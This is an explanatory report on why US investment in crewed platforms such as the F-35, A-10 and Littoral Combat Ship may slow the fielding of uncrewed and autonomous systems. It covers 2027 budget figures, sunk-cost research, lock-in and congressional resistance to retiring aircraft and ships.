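# How Investment in Crewed Platforms Slows Military Adoption of Autonomous Systems

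## Legacy platforms and the systems meant to join or replace them

Armed forces organize most of what they do around platforms, the aircraft, ships, tanks and other vehicles that carry weapons or sensors. The most expensive platforms are crewed, meaning that people ride in them (official papers often still say "manned"). Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine now build millions of uncrewed systems a year to use against each other. The United States has the largest military budget in the world, but new uncrewed systems have reached its ordinary units more slowly than the country's leaders have asked. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies."

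One explanation for the slow adoption of autonomous systems is that legacy platforms impede it. A legacy platform is one of any age that is already in service or production, with money, people and industry committed to it. The F-35 fighter, which the United States still buys by the dozen, is a legacy platform, and so is an aircraft carrier from the 1970s.

### Why a platform lasts for decades

The US Navy designs its nuclear-powered carriers to serve for about fifty years, with an overhaul near the midpoint in which a shipyard replaces the reactor fuel and rebuilds much of the ship. The USS Nimitz joined the fleet in 1975 and was still in service in 2025. Fighters have shorter design lives, measured in flight hours, but an air force can keep them flying longer by strengthening the structure and replacing the radar, engines and software. Each upgrade usually costs less than a new design, so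 fleets tend to stay in service longer than planned.

The F-15 fighter first flew in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon requested $3.85 billion for the F-15 and its newest version for fiscal year 2027, including 24 new aircraft. It also requested $1.6 billion for the F-16, in service since 1979, and $4.9 billion for the midlife overhaul of aircraft carriers.

The Congressional Research Service warns that its figures leave out the cost of housing these weapons, maintaining them and paying the people who operate them. A fighter squadron needs runways, hangars and large training ranges. It also needs pilots, who train for years on aircraft bought for the purpose (the 2027 request included $810 million for 23 new trainers), and even more maintainers.

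A squadron also relies on suppliers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the committee's draft bill, has separate F-35 entries for spare parts, a new radar, an engine upgrade and a better power and cooling system, each of which means work for particular firms. Doctrine, the taught understanding of how a force fights, is harder to price. A navy that has trained for generations to fight with a deck full of crewed jets has written its exercises, war plans and officers' schooling around them, and little of this transfers easily to drones.

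### Uncrewed, autonomous, AI-enabled

A weapon can be uncrewed, autonomous or AI-enabled without being either of the other two, though public discussion often treats the three terms as one thing. An uncrewed system has nobody on board. An autonomous system can carry out a task by making its own decisions onboard. An AI-enabled system relies on software that has learned from data, whatever that software does.

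The small attack drones used in the Ukraine war are uncrewed but mostly not autonomous. A soldier steers each drone into its target using the video from its camera. Many now carry some AI to improve the odds of a hit, but Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, judges that most are only as effective as their pilots. A growing number trail a fiber-optic cable back to the pilot because the enemy can jam a radio link. Onboard decision-making would also get around jamming, but Steckler thinks the technology is not yet good enough.

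The Phalanx gun is an example of autonomy on a crewed platform. US warships have carried it since 1980 as a last defense against missiles. Once the crew sets it to automatic mode, it uses radar and conventional programming to search for incoming threats, select one and fire, with no further human decision.

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is AI-enabled software that picks out possible targets in images and helps staff officers process them. According to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Such software makes existing aircraft more useful, so people with a stake in those aircraft have little reason to resist it, but they do have reason to resist an uncrewed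 aircraft that could do a fighter's job. Rapid uptake of military AI is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a force will accept autonomous vehicles.

### Loyal wingmen and carrier drones

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft built to fly and fight alongside a crewed fighter. The fighter's pilot assigns it tasks, such as scouting ahead or firing a missile, and the aircraft does most of its own flying. The US Air Force's loyal wingman program is called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA).

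A carrier drone takes off from and lands on an aircraft carrier, which is among the harder tasks for any aircraft. The US Navy's carrier drone is the MQ-25 Stingray, a tanker that refuels crewed jets in the air so they can fly farther.

Both of these support crewed aircraft and leave their place in the force intact. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, or chief budget official, described the official aim in those terms in April 2026, telling reporters that "manned-unmanned teaming is the future of combat" (DefenseScoop, 2026). An uncrewed bomber meant to take over the missions of crewed jets would compete with them for deck space, money and pilots' jobs, so a service would probably be warier of it. A service may therefore adopt uncrewed aircraft fairly quickly in a supporting role and still hold back those that would replace crewed aircraft.

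### Who decides

The armed services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) state what they need and run most weapons programs. The secretary of defense and the department's other civilian leaders can overrule them. The president sends the resulting budget request to Congress, where the armed services committees write a law that authorizes programs and the appropriations committees write a separate law that provides the money. Contractors have no vote, but they build the weapons, advise on what is feasible and employ people in legislators' districts.

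These groups often disagree. In its 2027 request, the Pentagon proposed reducing or ending funding for the Army's Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would instead provide $493 million for additional Black Hawks and $456 million for additional Chinooks. It would also stop the Air Force from retiring more than two of its U-2s, crewed spy planes that first flew in 1955. But the committee also set aside $240 million for the Gray Eagle, an uncrewed aircraft for which the Pentagon had requested only about $60 million. Uncrewed systems can become legacy platforms too. Like the helicopters, the Gray Eagle already has a manufacturer and users, and that may matter more in Congress than whether an aircraft carries a crew.

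To last, a new system needs to become a program of record, a weapons program with its own approved requirement and its own line in the multi-year budget. Without that status, it depends on whatever money someone finds for it each year. Some drone makers dislike this arrangement. In Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy*, Brandon Tseng, co-founder of the drone company Shield AI, argues that the government should not lock itself into a program of record of 17 or 20 years for a product that will look very different in two or three. Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, wants the government to return to the market every two to three years. Both men would profit from that way of buying, though Tseng's point about the pace of change is hard to dispute.

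### The claim, and what would count for or against it

The claim to be tested is that commitments to crewed platforms have caused delays in fielding uncrewed and autonomous ones. Fielding a system means giving it to units that can use it, which is much more than demonstrating or buying it.

Slow fielding of autonomous systems does not prove that investment in crewed platforms delays them, because it has other possible causes. Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, the difficulty of integrating new systems, and oversight. Culture and politics are clearly related to existing fleets, and bureaucracy may be, but some of the others are not. For example, Steckler reports that the best object-detection models able to run on a drone's own hardware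 perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and canceling a fighter program would not increase the computing power a small drone can carry.

The best evidence that investment in crewed platforms slows the adoption of autonomous systems would be a case where a service shelved a working autonomous system to protect an older crewed one. The autonomous system would have passed its tests and met a need the service had stated, and the money would then have gone to crewed aircraft. The claim would be weaker if the service dropped the system because it did not work or because nobody had a use for it.

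A service that wants to protect its jets can write a requirement no drone could meet and then cancel the drone for failing it. On paper, this looks much the same as an honest judgment that the drone is immature, so the official reasons for a cancellation need checking against the test record and against where the money went afterward. Countries with few crewed aircraft offer another check. If they field drones no faster than the United States does, given similar needs, legacy investment is probably not the main cause of delay.

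Steckler also expects that a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of the barriers, but that some technical and industrial problems could not be solved quickly even with abundant money. A delay that would shrink under enough pressure is partly a choice, and legacy commitments could be one reason for it. They may not be, because careful testing also slows adoption in peacetime, and Steckler wants to modernize that safeguard and keep it. Even proof that legacy commitments cause delay would not show whether the old fleet gets funded by mistake or because keeping it is cheaper.

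### The money in 2026

In April 2026 the administration asked for $1.45 trillion for the Department of Defense, which it also calls the Department of War. That is 44 percent more than the $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026 (press reports round the request up to $1.5 trillion). The request alone might suggest that the delay in adopting autonomous systems is ending. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the total into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress provides through its regular annual bills, and $350 billion of mandatory money. Congress would have to pass the mandatory part separately by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by simple majority.

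According to DefenseScoop, the request includes $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone weapons and systems such as CCA. The comparable figures a year earlier were $13.4 billion and $3.1 billion. The $75 billion reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) covers both drones and counter-drone weapons, and is about 5 percent of the whole request.

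Most of the drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon created to unify its efforts to mass-produce uncrewed systems. According to Task & Purpose, the office received $225.9 million in 2026, which would make the increase more than two hundredfold. The fourfold rise from $13.4 billion is a fairer measure, because the new figure includes work that was previously funded elsewhere. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) showed how scattered that work had been.

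Not all of the $13.4 billion was for autonomy in the strict sense. It included $9.4 billion for "unmanned and remotely operated" aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

The Pentagon did not propose to pay for drones by shrinking the crewed fleet. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) advertises 46 percent growth in ship procurement and 26 percent in air power funding. Among the aircraft programs that the Congressional Research Service lists one by one, crewed fighters account for about $36 billion and uncrewed aircraft for about $5.8 billion. That list does not include the DAWG, whose money is of a different kind:

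| Program (2027 request, billions of dollars) | Regular annual money | One-time money |
|---|---|---|
| F-35, crewed fighter | 9.07 | 12.31 |
| F-47, crewed fighter in development | 5.04 | none |
| CCA, loyal wingman | 2.58 | none |
| MQ-25, carrier drone | 1.75 | none |
| DAWG, uncrewed systems of many kinds | 1.00 | 53.6 |

*Source: Congressional Research Service.*

CCA and the MQ-25 have modest sums in the regular budget, but nearly all of the DAWG's money depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress had not moved forward by September 2026. That month, Lt. Gen. Steven Marks, who works on the Pentagon's drone effort, warned that momentum would wane if the office did not get "something," according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said the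 department could trade "exquisite weapons and systems" for low-cost autonomous ones if the bill failed, as Freedberg reported in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026). If the claim about legacy platforms is right, the department will find that trade the hardest to make. Hurst was more guarded in September, saying that some purchases might have to wait until 2028.

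Congressional committees have so far offered the DAWG a small fraction of the request. House appropriators would give it $1 billion. Senate appropriators would add $3 billion to the regular budget, under 6 percent of the one-time sum the Pentagon wanted. They treated the F-35 more generously, moving $5.7 billion of its $12.3 billion in one-time money into the regular budget because the program needs "recurring, annual investment." That money would pay for 25 more aircraft, among other things.

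This is probably partly a case of a legacy platform beating a newcomer, but the programs' differing ability to spend the money may also explain it. The F-35 has a production line that can absorb the money, whereas the DAWG would have had to spend in one year more than two hundred times what it had the year before. The Senate committee noted that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier round of one-time defense money, the department had committed only half of it.

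The department is running on a stopgap law that freezes spending levels through December 11, 2026 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). Hurst expected the final decisions to slip into the new calendar year.

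## How money already spent on old platforms holds back new ones

A sunk cost is money already spent that no present decision can recover. If an air force paid $80 million for a fighter ten years ago, that money is gone whether it keeps flying the aircraft or scraps it, so the price should not affect the choice. The runways, simulators and trained mechanics it already has for the fighter can affect the choice a great deal, however, because a drone may need new ones. Past investment can therefore slow the adoption of drones either because officials mistakenly count sunk costs or because they correctly judge that the old aircraft is cheaper.

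### When replacing a platform saves money

An air force deciding whether to replace a platform should compare two yearly costs. For the platform it already owns, only the avoidable cost counts, which is the money it would stop spending if it retired the platform. For the new system the full cost counts, because the air force has not yet paid any of it. That is the purchase price divided by the years of service, plus the yearly running cost. The air force may also need several of the new systems to do the old platform's work. Replacement saves money when

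n × (P ÷ L + r) < A

Here n is the number of new systems that match one old platform, P is the price of each, L is its service life in years, r is its yearly running cost, and A is the old platform's avoidable yearly cost. The formula does not include what the air force paid for the old platform.

In a hypothetical example, a fighter cost $80 million to buy and costs $7 million a year to run. A drone costs $30 million, lasts ten years and costs $1.5 million a year to run, for a total of $4.5 million a year. If the air force needs two drones to match the fighter, it would pay $9 million a year to save $7 million, so it should keep the fighter. If one drone is enough, it would pay $4.5 million a year to save $7 million, so it should replace the fighter.

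Now suppose that $3 million of the fighter's yearly cost is its share of a base and a training school. Those stay open when a single aircraft retires, so retiring one fighter saves only $4 million, and keeping it is again cheaper than replacing it, even with one drone. If a whole wing of 72 fighters retires together and the base and school close, the air force saves $504 million a year and pays $324 million for 72 drones (assuming the drones' running cost covers their own bases). But if officials weigh the fighters one at a time, they find each time that a $4.5 million drone would avoid only $4 million in fighter costs, and they keep all 72.

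Paying for upgrades can also delay replacement. Suppose two drones are needed and the fighter's whole $7 million annual cost is avoidable, but the fighter needs a $30 million overhaul to fly for another ten years. The overhaul adds $3 million a year to the cost of keeping it, bringing the total to $10 million, so the drones are cheaper at $9 million. Once the air force has paid for the overhaul, that $30 million is sunk too. The avoidable cost falls back to $7 million, and keeping the fighter is the right choice for the next decade. An air force that approves overhauls without considering replacements at the same time can keep the old aircraft indefinitely, and each decision to keep it will be correct because the overhaul has already been paid for.

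The sum leaves out interest, which makes new purchases a little less attractive, and the value of not risking a pilot, which favors the drone. But most arguments are about n. Officials can estimate prices and running costs, at least roughly, but to estimate n they must judge what the old platform would do in a war and whether a drone could do it. A drone that stays over a target for a day might replace several crewed aircraft, while for other missions no number of today's drones would be enough.

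### Four explanations for delay

When a force keeps an old platform and a drone program stalls, observers tend to offer one of four explanations. Each concerns a different part of the comparison between the old platform and the drones, and each would need different evidence to support it.

| Explanation | What happens in the comparison | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost error | Officials count the price they once paid for the old platform | Support for the platform rises with past spending when future costs and performance are the same, and falls when new people take over |
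| Lock-in | The old platform's avoidable cost is low, or the new system needs its own bases, training and suppliers | Analysts with no stake in the platform also recommend keeping it, and the answer changes when a whole fleet retires |
| Organizational interest | Officials weigh their own budgets, jobs or rank along with the public cost | Opposition comes from the people who would lose, including when little money is at stake |
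| Technical immaturity | The force would need too many of the new systems, or no number would do | The system fails fair tests, and forces with no old platform to protect also decline it |

These causes can operate together, as when a service protects its jets by writing a requirement that no drone could meet. The most useful cases are those where one or two of the causes are clearly absent.

In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million toward technology that would let one person control several drones at once. Scharre (2014) reported in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* that the Air Force had not complied, and that its officials informally described the idea as a "decade after next" investment. Sunk cost and lock-in are implausible explanations, since the sum was tiny by Pentagon standards and the project would have improved drones that the Air Force already flew.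 Immature technology is a more plausible explanation, because early trials had overloaded the operators and frustrated them with poor controls. But the Army was about to introduce a ground station from which one operator could control two Gray Eagles, which are nearly the same aircraft as the Air Force's Predators. The technology was apparently good enough for the Army, whose leaders are not pilots. Scharre had worked on uncrewed-systems policy in Gates's Pentagon, so he was not a neutral observer, but the comparison between the two services does not depend on his opinion.

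According to Schneider (2023), in *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, the Air Force resisted cruise missiles in the 1970s because it feared that they would reduce the chance of funding for its new B-1 bomber. It did not yet have a fleet of B-1s, so its resistance came from organizational interest in aircraft it hoped to buy rather than attachment to past spending. Schneider credits Congress and several presidential administrations with saving most of the cruise and ballistic missile technology now in the American arsenal, although Congress is the obstacle in the discussion below.

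These causes of delay need different remedies. An instruction to ignore past spending could correct a sunk-cost error but not lock-in, which calls for retiring whole fleets together with their bases and schools. When an organization is protecting its own interests, someone outside it usually has to overrule it. If the drone does not work, it needs more research, and retiring the old platform early would leave a gap in capability.

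### Evidence for the sunk-cost error

The sunk-cost error is the best known of the four explanations, and psychologists have tested it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked college students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and later a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to fall on the same weekend, and the students could not sell or return either ticket. Since both payments were gone, everyone should have chosen Wisconsin, but only 28 of the 61 students did.

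Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real purchases. In 1982, the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University theater were randomly charged either the normal price of $15 or a price $2 or $7 lower. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment measured real behavior, which is a strength, but each group ended up with fewer than 20 people, and the effect faded after about six months, while weapons programs last for decades.

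The experiment closest to military procurement asked students to imagine running a company that was building a plane radar could not detect. The company had completed 90 percent of the $10 million project when another firm began selling a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining 10 percent of the money to finish the project. Only 10 of 60 other students said they would spend $1 million on such a plane when nothing had yet been invested. Arkes and Blumer then raised the price of the new project to $10 million, in case students had thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

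That looks like a dramatic error, but neither version is an exact comparison. The $1 million version offered a worse plane for the remaining cost of the unfinished project, and the $10 million version offered an equivalent plane at a higher cost. Finishing a $10 million aircraft for $1 million is a better bargain than either, so some of the 41 may have reasoned correctly. The same ambiguity exists in real weapons programs. A nearly finished program costs little to complete, so a legislator who votes to complete it may be ignoring sunk costs entirely.

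A more important result for the military may be that students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those who had not. If past spending makes officials more optimistic about a platform, the error could enter a budget document as what looks like a technical forecast of the platform's performance. Previous economics courses did not reduce the effect.

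Later experiments have given mixed results, especially those with money at stake. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, 268 people who had worked to earn a 10 percent chance of winning $10 could swap it for a 20 percent chance at no cost, and 23 percent kept the worse lottery. Because some people keep whatever they have, a second group of 197 received the worse lottery as a gift, and 7 percent kept it. The difference suggests that the effort mattered, although most people in both groups switched.

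*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found that the more participants had already invested in a project, the less likely they were to continue it with a further investment. This is the opposite of the usual sunk cost error. The paper did reproduce that error when it asked about hypothetical scenarios, so part of the classic finding may depend on asking people what they would do. In a famous 1976 study by Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing choice if they had been responsible for it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat that study, one with mixed results and one that failed. Zhu and Feldman's *Revisiting the psychology of waste* successfully repeated two of the three studies in a related 1996 paper by Arkes on people's dislike of wastefulness.

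The best evidence about large organizations comes from company mergers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied American deals in which the buyer agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and the completion of the deal, the buyer paid more for the same business by chance. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these chance changes in cost made buyers 8 to 9 percent less likely to sell the business later. The effect disappeared in comparison deals where market movements did not change the price, so it is hard to attribute to the general state of the economy.

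Guenzel also found that the effect shrank by 30 to 50 percent after the chief executive who made the purchase left, so much of it seems to come from individuals. The Pentagon moves officers between jobs every few years, which should weaken the error there, but a member of Congress may defend the same weapon for decades. The effect was also weaker in firms that were short of money. If that holds for governments, the error should do the most damage when defense budgets are growing fast, as they are now. Whether it does hold is very uncertain, because a defense ministry has no profits or share price to keep its spending in check.

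When a politician defends a project by citing past spending, that is weak evidence of the sunk cost error, because a legislator protecting local jobs also has reason to make that argument. Arkes and Blumer quote two senators who in 1981 defended an expensive waterway between the Tennessee and Tombigbee rivers by saying that stopping it would waste the money already invested. They add that the senators may have had other motives, and that both apparently thought this argument would persuade people better than the alternatives.

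Armed forces do sometimes write off large sums. According to the advocacy group Citizens Against Government Waste (CAGW, 2025), the Army ended its M10 Booker light tank program in June 2025 after spending $1 billion, and decided to store or scrap the vehicles it had. The Army had wanted a tank that aircraft could drop by parachute. It gave up on that in 2015, and its chief technology officer later said that was the time to cancel. The sunk-cost error may explain some of the ten-year delay, but a large bureaucracy might have taken that long anyway.

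### What existing forces cost to run

Past purchases also commit a force to future spending, regardless of anyone's psychology. Of the $961 billion that the Pentagon requested for 2026, $558 billion (58 percent) was for operation and support, which covers military pay and the cost of operating and maintaining the force, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *DoD’s 2026 Budget Request* (2026). Another $384 billion (40 percent) was for acquisition, which covers research, development and purchases.

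The request included $113 billion of one-time money, 79 percent of it for acquisition. Without the one-time money, operation and support would take about 63 percent of the total. Acquisition money also pays for upgrades that extend the lives of existing weapons, so not all of it is available for new kinds.

These figures overstate the burden of crewed platforms, because operation and support spending also covers health care, infantry and the crews of drones. But these costs still limit what a service can do within a fixed budget. The Congressional Budget Office expects the costs of wages, services and materials to rise faster than general inflation, so keeping the same force will take more money each year. In an earlier projection, reported by Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors, the office expected annual defense costs to grow by $99 billion over the decade starting in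 2029. Operation and support would account for 64 percent of the increase, and developing and buying weapons for 32 percent.

New programs have historically fared poorly in this competition. Scharre calculated in 2014 that uncrewed systems received 5 percent of spending on research, development and procurement, even though many official documents praised them. Schneider finds that the services are more likely to cut emerging technologies when budgets are lean. This seems at odds with Guenzel's finding that financial pressure makes companies less attached to expensive mistakes. A likely reason for the difference is that a company short of cash sells whatever loses money, while a service first cuts the programs with the fewest defenders, such as experimental drones, which have no base and few users to speak up for them.

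A service could avoid that outcome by retiring an old fleet and using the savings. As the invented example suggests, the large savings come from retiring a whole fleet, along with its depots and schools. Closing the depots and schools also provokes the strongest local resistance.

### Retirements that Congress has blocked

Congress can stop a military service from retiring aircraft or ships by forbidding it in law, setting a minimum number the service must keep, or funding their operation and upgrades. It has used these powers on uncrewed aircraft as well as crewed ones.

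The RQ-4 Global Hawk is a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that can fly for more than 30 hours. In early 2012 the Air Force proposed to retire one version, the Block 30, and rely on the crewed U-2 instead, expecting to save $2.5 billion over five years. Congress refused. Two years later the Air Force proposed to retire the U-2 and keep the Global Hawk, and Congress refused that too. Congress did not allow the Block 30 to be retired until 2022. Steckler reports that the Air Force wanted to move the Global Hawk's funding to a drone better equipped for heavy electronic interference. The House and Senate appropriations committees repeatedly blocked the move because they were dissatisfied with the Air Force's plans for a replacement.

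The simplest explanation for why Congress protected the Global Hawk is that a service already owned it, as with the extra money for the Gray Eagle. A preference for crewed aircraft does not explain the decision, since the Global Hawk carries no pilot and Congress kept both it and the crewed aircraft. In the later disputes, protecting what a service already owned worked against a more modern drone. Buying uncrewed systems in large numbers today will therefore not, by itself, make a force quicker to adopt the next generation.

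The A-10 Thunderbolt II (the Warthog) is a slow, armored, single-pilot jet that supports ground troops. In 2014 the Air Force asked to retire the whole fleet, estimating savings of $4.2 billion over five years, but Congress prohibited it. Partial retirements began years later. In April 2026 the Air Force extended the aircraft's service to 2030. Two months later the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense policy bill, with measures to keep the A-10 combat-ready until then while the Air Force tests autonomous aircraft that might take over its mission (Scanlon, 2026, *House panel backs A-10 Warthog through 2030, eyes autonomous successors*). *What if the A-10 had AI & electronic-warfare gear?* (Novelly, 2026) describes lawmakers' interest in giving the aircraft new missions instead.

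A service escapes lock-in by closing the shared facilities that support an old fleet, which makes their cost avoidable. Returning to the old fleet then requires new money. McKee (2026), in *A-10 extension won't save Arizona's Warthog mission, Air Force says*, reported that most of the A-10 fleet's supporting infrastructure would disappear even though the aircraft would stay.

In July 2026 Representative Abe Hamadeh, an Arizona Republican, introduced the BRRRRT Act to reverse the A-10's retirement. It would require the Air Force to keep at least 126 of the aircraft and to rebuild the maintenance depot, pilot training and weapons course that it had spent a year dismantling (Scanlon, 2026, *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying*). It would halt the retirement until a fully certified replacement is in operation (D'Urso, 2026, *‘BRRRRT Act’ Introduced in U.S. Congress*). Its text also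 provides for tests of autonomous systems (D'Urso, 2026, *BRRRRT Act’s Text Reveals New Details About Plan to Save the A-10s*). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The list of sponsors partly supports the local-interest explanation. The cosponsors include members from Georgia and Missouri, where the last two A-10 bases are, and Hamadeh's state is losing its A-10s. But the bill's Democratic co-leader, Don Davis, represents North Carolina, which has no A-10 base. The Air Force has not named an aircraft to replace the A-10, so the sponsors' public argument has substance whatever their motives.

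The clearest case of local interest is the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. In March 2022, after repeated engine trouble and the failure of a submarine-hunting system meant for the ships, the Navy proposed retiring nine of them, which were only about four years old on average. It expected to save about $4.3 billion over five years. Congress let it retire only four. Defenders pointed out that the ships had most of their lives ahead of them. That is a good reason to keep a useful ship, since a replacement would cost new money, but if the ship cannot do its job, the argument amounts to regret over the purchase price. Steckler attributes the program's survival to years of lobbying by members of both parties to protect thousands of manufacturing jobs. In 2017, a senator from Wisconsin, where one of the shipyards is, warned of job losses if the Navy did not buy three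 more.

In 2012, the Navy tried to retire seven of its Ticonderoga-class cruisers and spend the savings on newer technology, but Congress gave it money to modernize them instead. According to CAGW's account of a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, the Navy has spent $3.7 billion on the work since 2015, including about $1.84 billion on four ships that it retired before they deployed again. It will finish the other three, but the work will not extend their service lives. CAGW, which campaigns against federal spending, blames members of Congress for much of this. But the auditors found serious fault with the Navy for poor planning and for dropping inspections that would have caught shoddy work, so the decision to keep the ships caused only part of the loss.

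Congress has also tried to protect fighters as a class. Federal law requires the Air Force to keep at least 1,145 of them. *Congress may alter Air Force fighter structure* (Stassis, 2026) reported in September that the service was below the minimum and that Congress might reconsider the makeup of the fighter force. When Congress first wrote such a minimum in 2015, it defined a fighter as an aircraft with a crew of one or two. Under that definition, no number of loyal wingmen, however good, can replace a fighter in meeting the minimum. The Air Force can still buy drones, but it cannot use them to justify having fewer fighters, so it cannot save the fighters' running costs.

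### Congress's reasons

Members of Congress who block retirements usually argue that the replacement is unproven or does not exist, and that retiring the old system would leave a gap. They rarely say that they are protecting jobs. Their argument is sometimes right. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office judged the Air Force's estimate of savings from retiring the A-10 incomplete, partly because other aircraft might have to fly the A-10's missions, which would add costs. A year later it found that the Air Force did not have good information about the gaps that the retirement would create.

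The services also have a record of overconfidence. The Air Force asked to retire the Global Hawk and keep the U-2, then asked for the opposite two years later. If Congress had approved both requests, the Air Force would have had neither aircraft. A retired fleet is hard to bring back once its pilots have moved on and its depots have closed, so when a replacement's performance is uncertain, it is sensible for a committee to ask for test results before giving up a working aircraft.

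Proving that a replacement works takes money, which the service hoped to get from retiring the old platform. If Congress insists on a working replacement first, the service has to pay for both fleets during the overlap. With the invented fighter and drone, where one drone is enough and the full $7 million is avoidable, each year of overlap costs an extra $4.5 million, and each year afterward saves $2.5 million. If the drone lasts ten years in all, an overlap of more than about three and a half years uses up everything the replacement would have saved. A short overlap is reasonably priced insurance against the replacement failing, but an open-ended one can make a good replacement look uneconomic. The A-10 bill would set no time limit on its requirement for a certified replacement. The House committee's plan would keep the aircraft until 2030 and test autonomous successors in the meantime,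 and its end date makes it less likely to become permanent.

Letting a service retire whatever platforms it chooses would not necessarily speed up the adoption of drones. In 2012 the Air Force wanted to give up an uncrewed aircraft in favor of a crewed one. When it tried to retire the A-10 two years later, one of its reasons was that it needed the mechanics for the F-35. Congress's refusals kept old platforms flying, but in both cases the main alternative was a crewed aircraft.

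## The procurement cycle and why it favors existing programs

A new drone can lose out to an existing platform even when nobody is arguing for the existing one. Before troops can use the drone, the Pentagon has to approve a need for it, find money in a future budget, develop and test it, and arrange its production. The existing platform went through these steps years ago and mainly needs Congress to renew its funding.

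### From an idea to a funded program

A requirement is an official statement of what a new weapon must be able to do. From 2003 until 2025, the services took their major requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A service drafted the document, other offices commented on it, and a council of senior officers from all the services approved it. Confirming a need and choosing a system to meet it can take one to two years, according to *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). Kathleen Hicks was deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter. They blame much of the delay on offices working one after another. Any of these offices could stop a program, but no single office's approval could ensure its success.

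An upgrade to an existing fighter gets through this stage more easily because the council approved the fighter's requirement long ago, and the service only has to amend it.

Approving a requirement does not fund it. The services plan their spending five years ahead and revise the plan each year, and they start drafting a budget about two years before they can spend it. The defense secretary's staff and the White House review the draft, and Congress then takes months to vote on it. Any of them can remove a program. A program of record already has a line in the plan, and officials usually start the next plan from the last one. Supporters of a new program have to persuade someone to cut an existing line, and the office that runs that line has staff who will argue against the cut.

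Suppose a regional command asked for a new drone in January 2020 and the council approved the requirement two years later. The services were then drafting the 2024 budget, so the money would have been due in October 2023. Congress did not pass that budget until March 2024, so the program could not have started until more than four years after the command's request.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found that the budget cycle also encourages programs to hold on to money. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), programs have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. This gives program offices a reason to sign large contracts quickly, before they lose the money to another program. By the time a better drone appears, older programs may have already committed the money that could have paid for it.

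### Continuing resolutions

When Congress has not passed a budget by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government at about the previous year's level. These laws normally bar the Pentagon from starting new programs or raising production rates. F-35 production can continue at last year's rate, but a new drone program cannot begin, even if both parties support it. Hicks and Sherman calculate that the department spent a total of nearly five years under continuing resolutions between 2011 and 2023. Congress never passed a regular defense budget for 2025.

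The current stopgap funding measure probably limits the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to roughly its 2026 budget, although House appropriators would give it more than four times as much for 2027.

A continuing resolution protects established programs and delays new ones, whether they are crewed or uncrewed. Because most of the large established programs are crewed, crewed platforms get most of the protection, whether or not anyone prefers them.

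### Development, testing and production

Once a major program is funded, it goes through formal reviews called milestones. At each one, a senior official decides whether the program may go on to the next stage, such as designing the full system or starting production, and can send it back or recommend ending it.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programs take just over 12 years on average from their start to their first usable capability, up from the year before. The 43 programs that had reached that point took an average of 132 months, or about 11 years, and another 17 that had not expected to need 149 months. GAO thinks the average will rise further because the figure excludes six programs that have yet to set a new date, most of them after long delays.

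These are the Pentagon's most expensive programs, including submarines and satellites, so a small drone should take much less time. New crewed platforms are also slow to develop. The M10 Booker light tank spent more than seven years in development before the Army canceled it. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after more than five years. When a replacement takes this long, the old platform stays in service, whether or not the replacement carries a crew.

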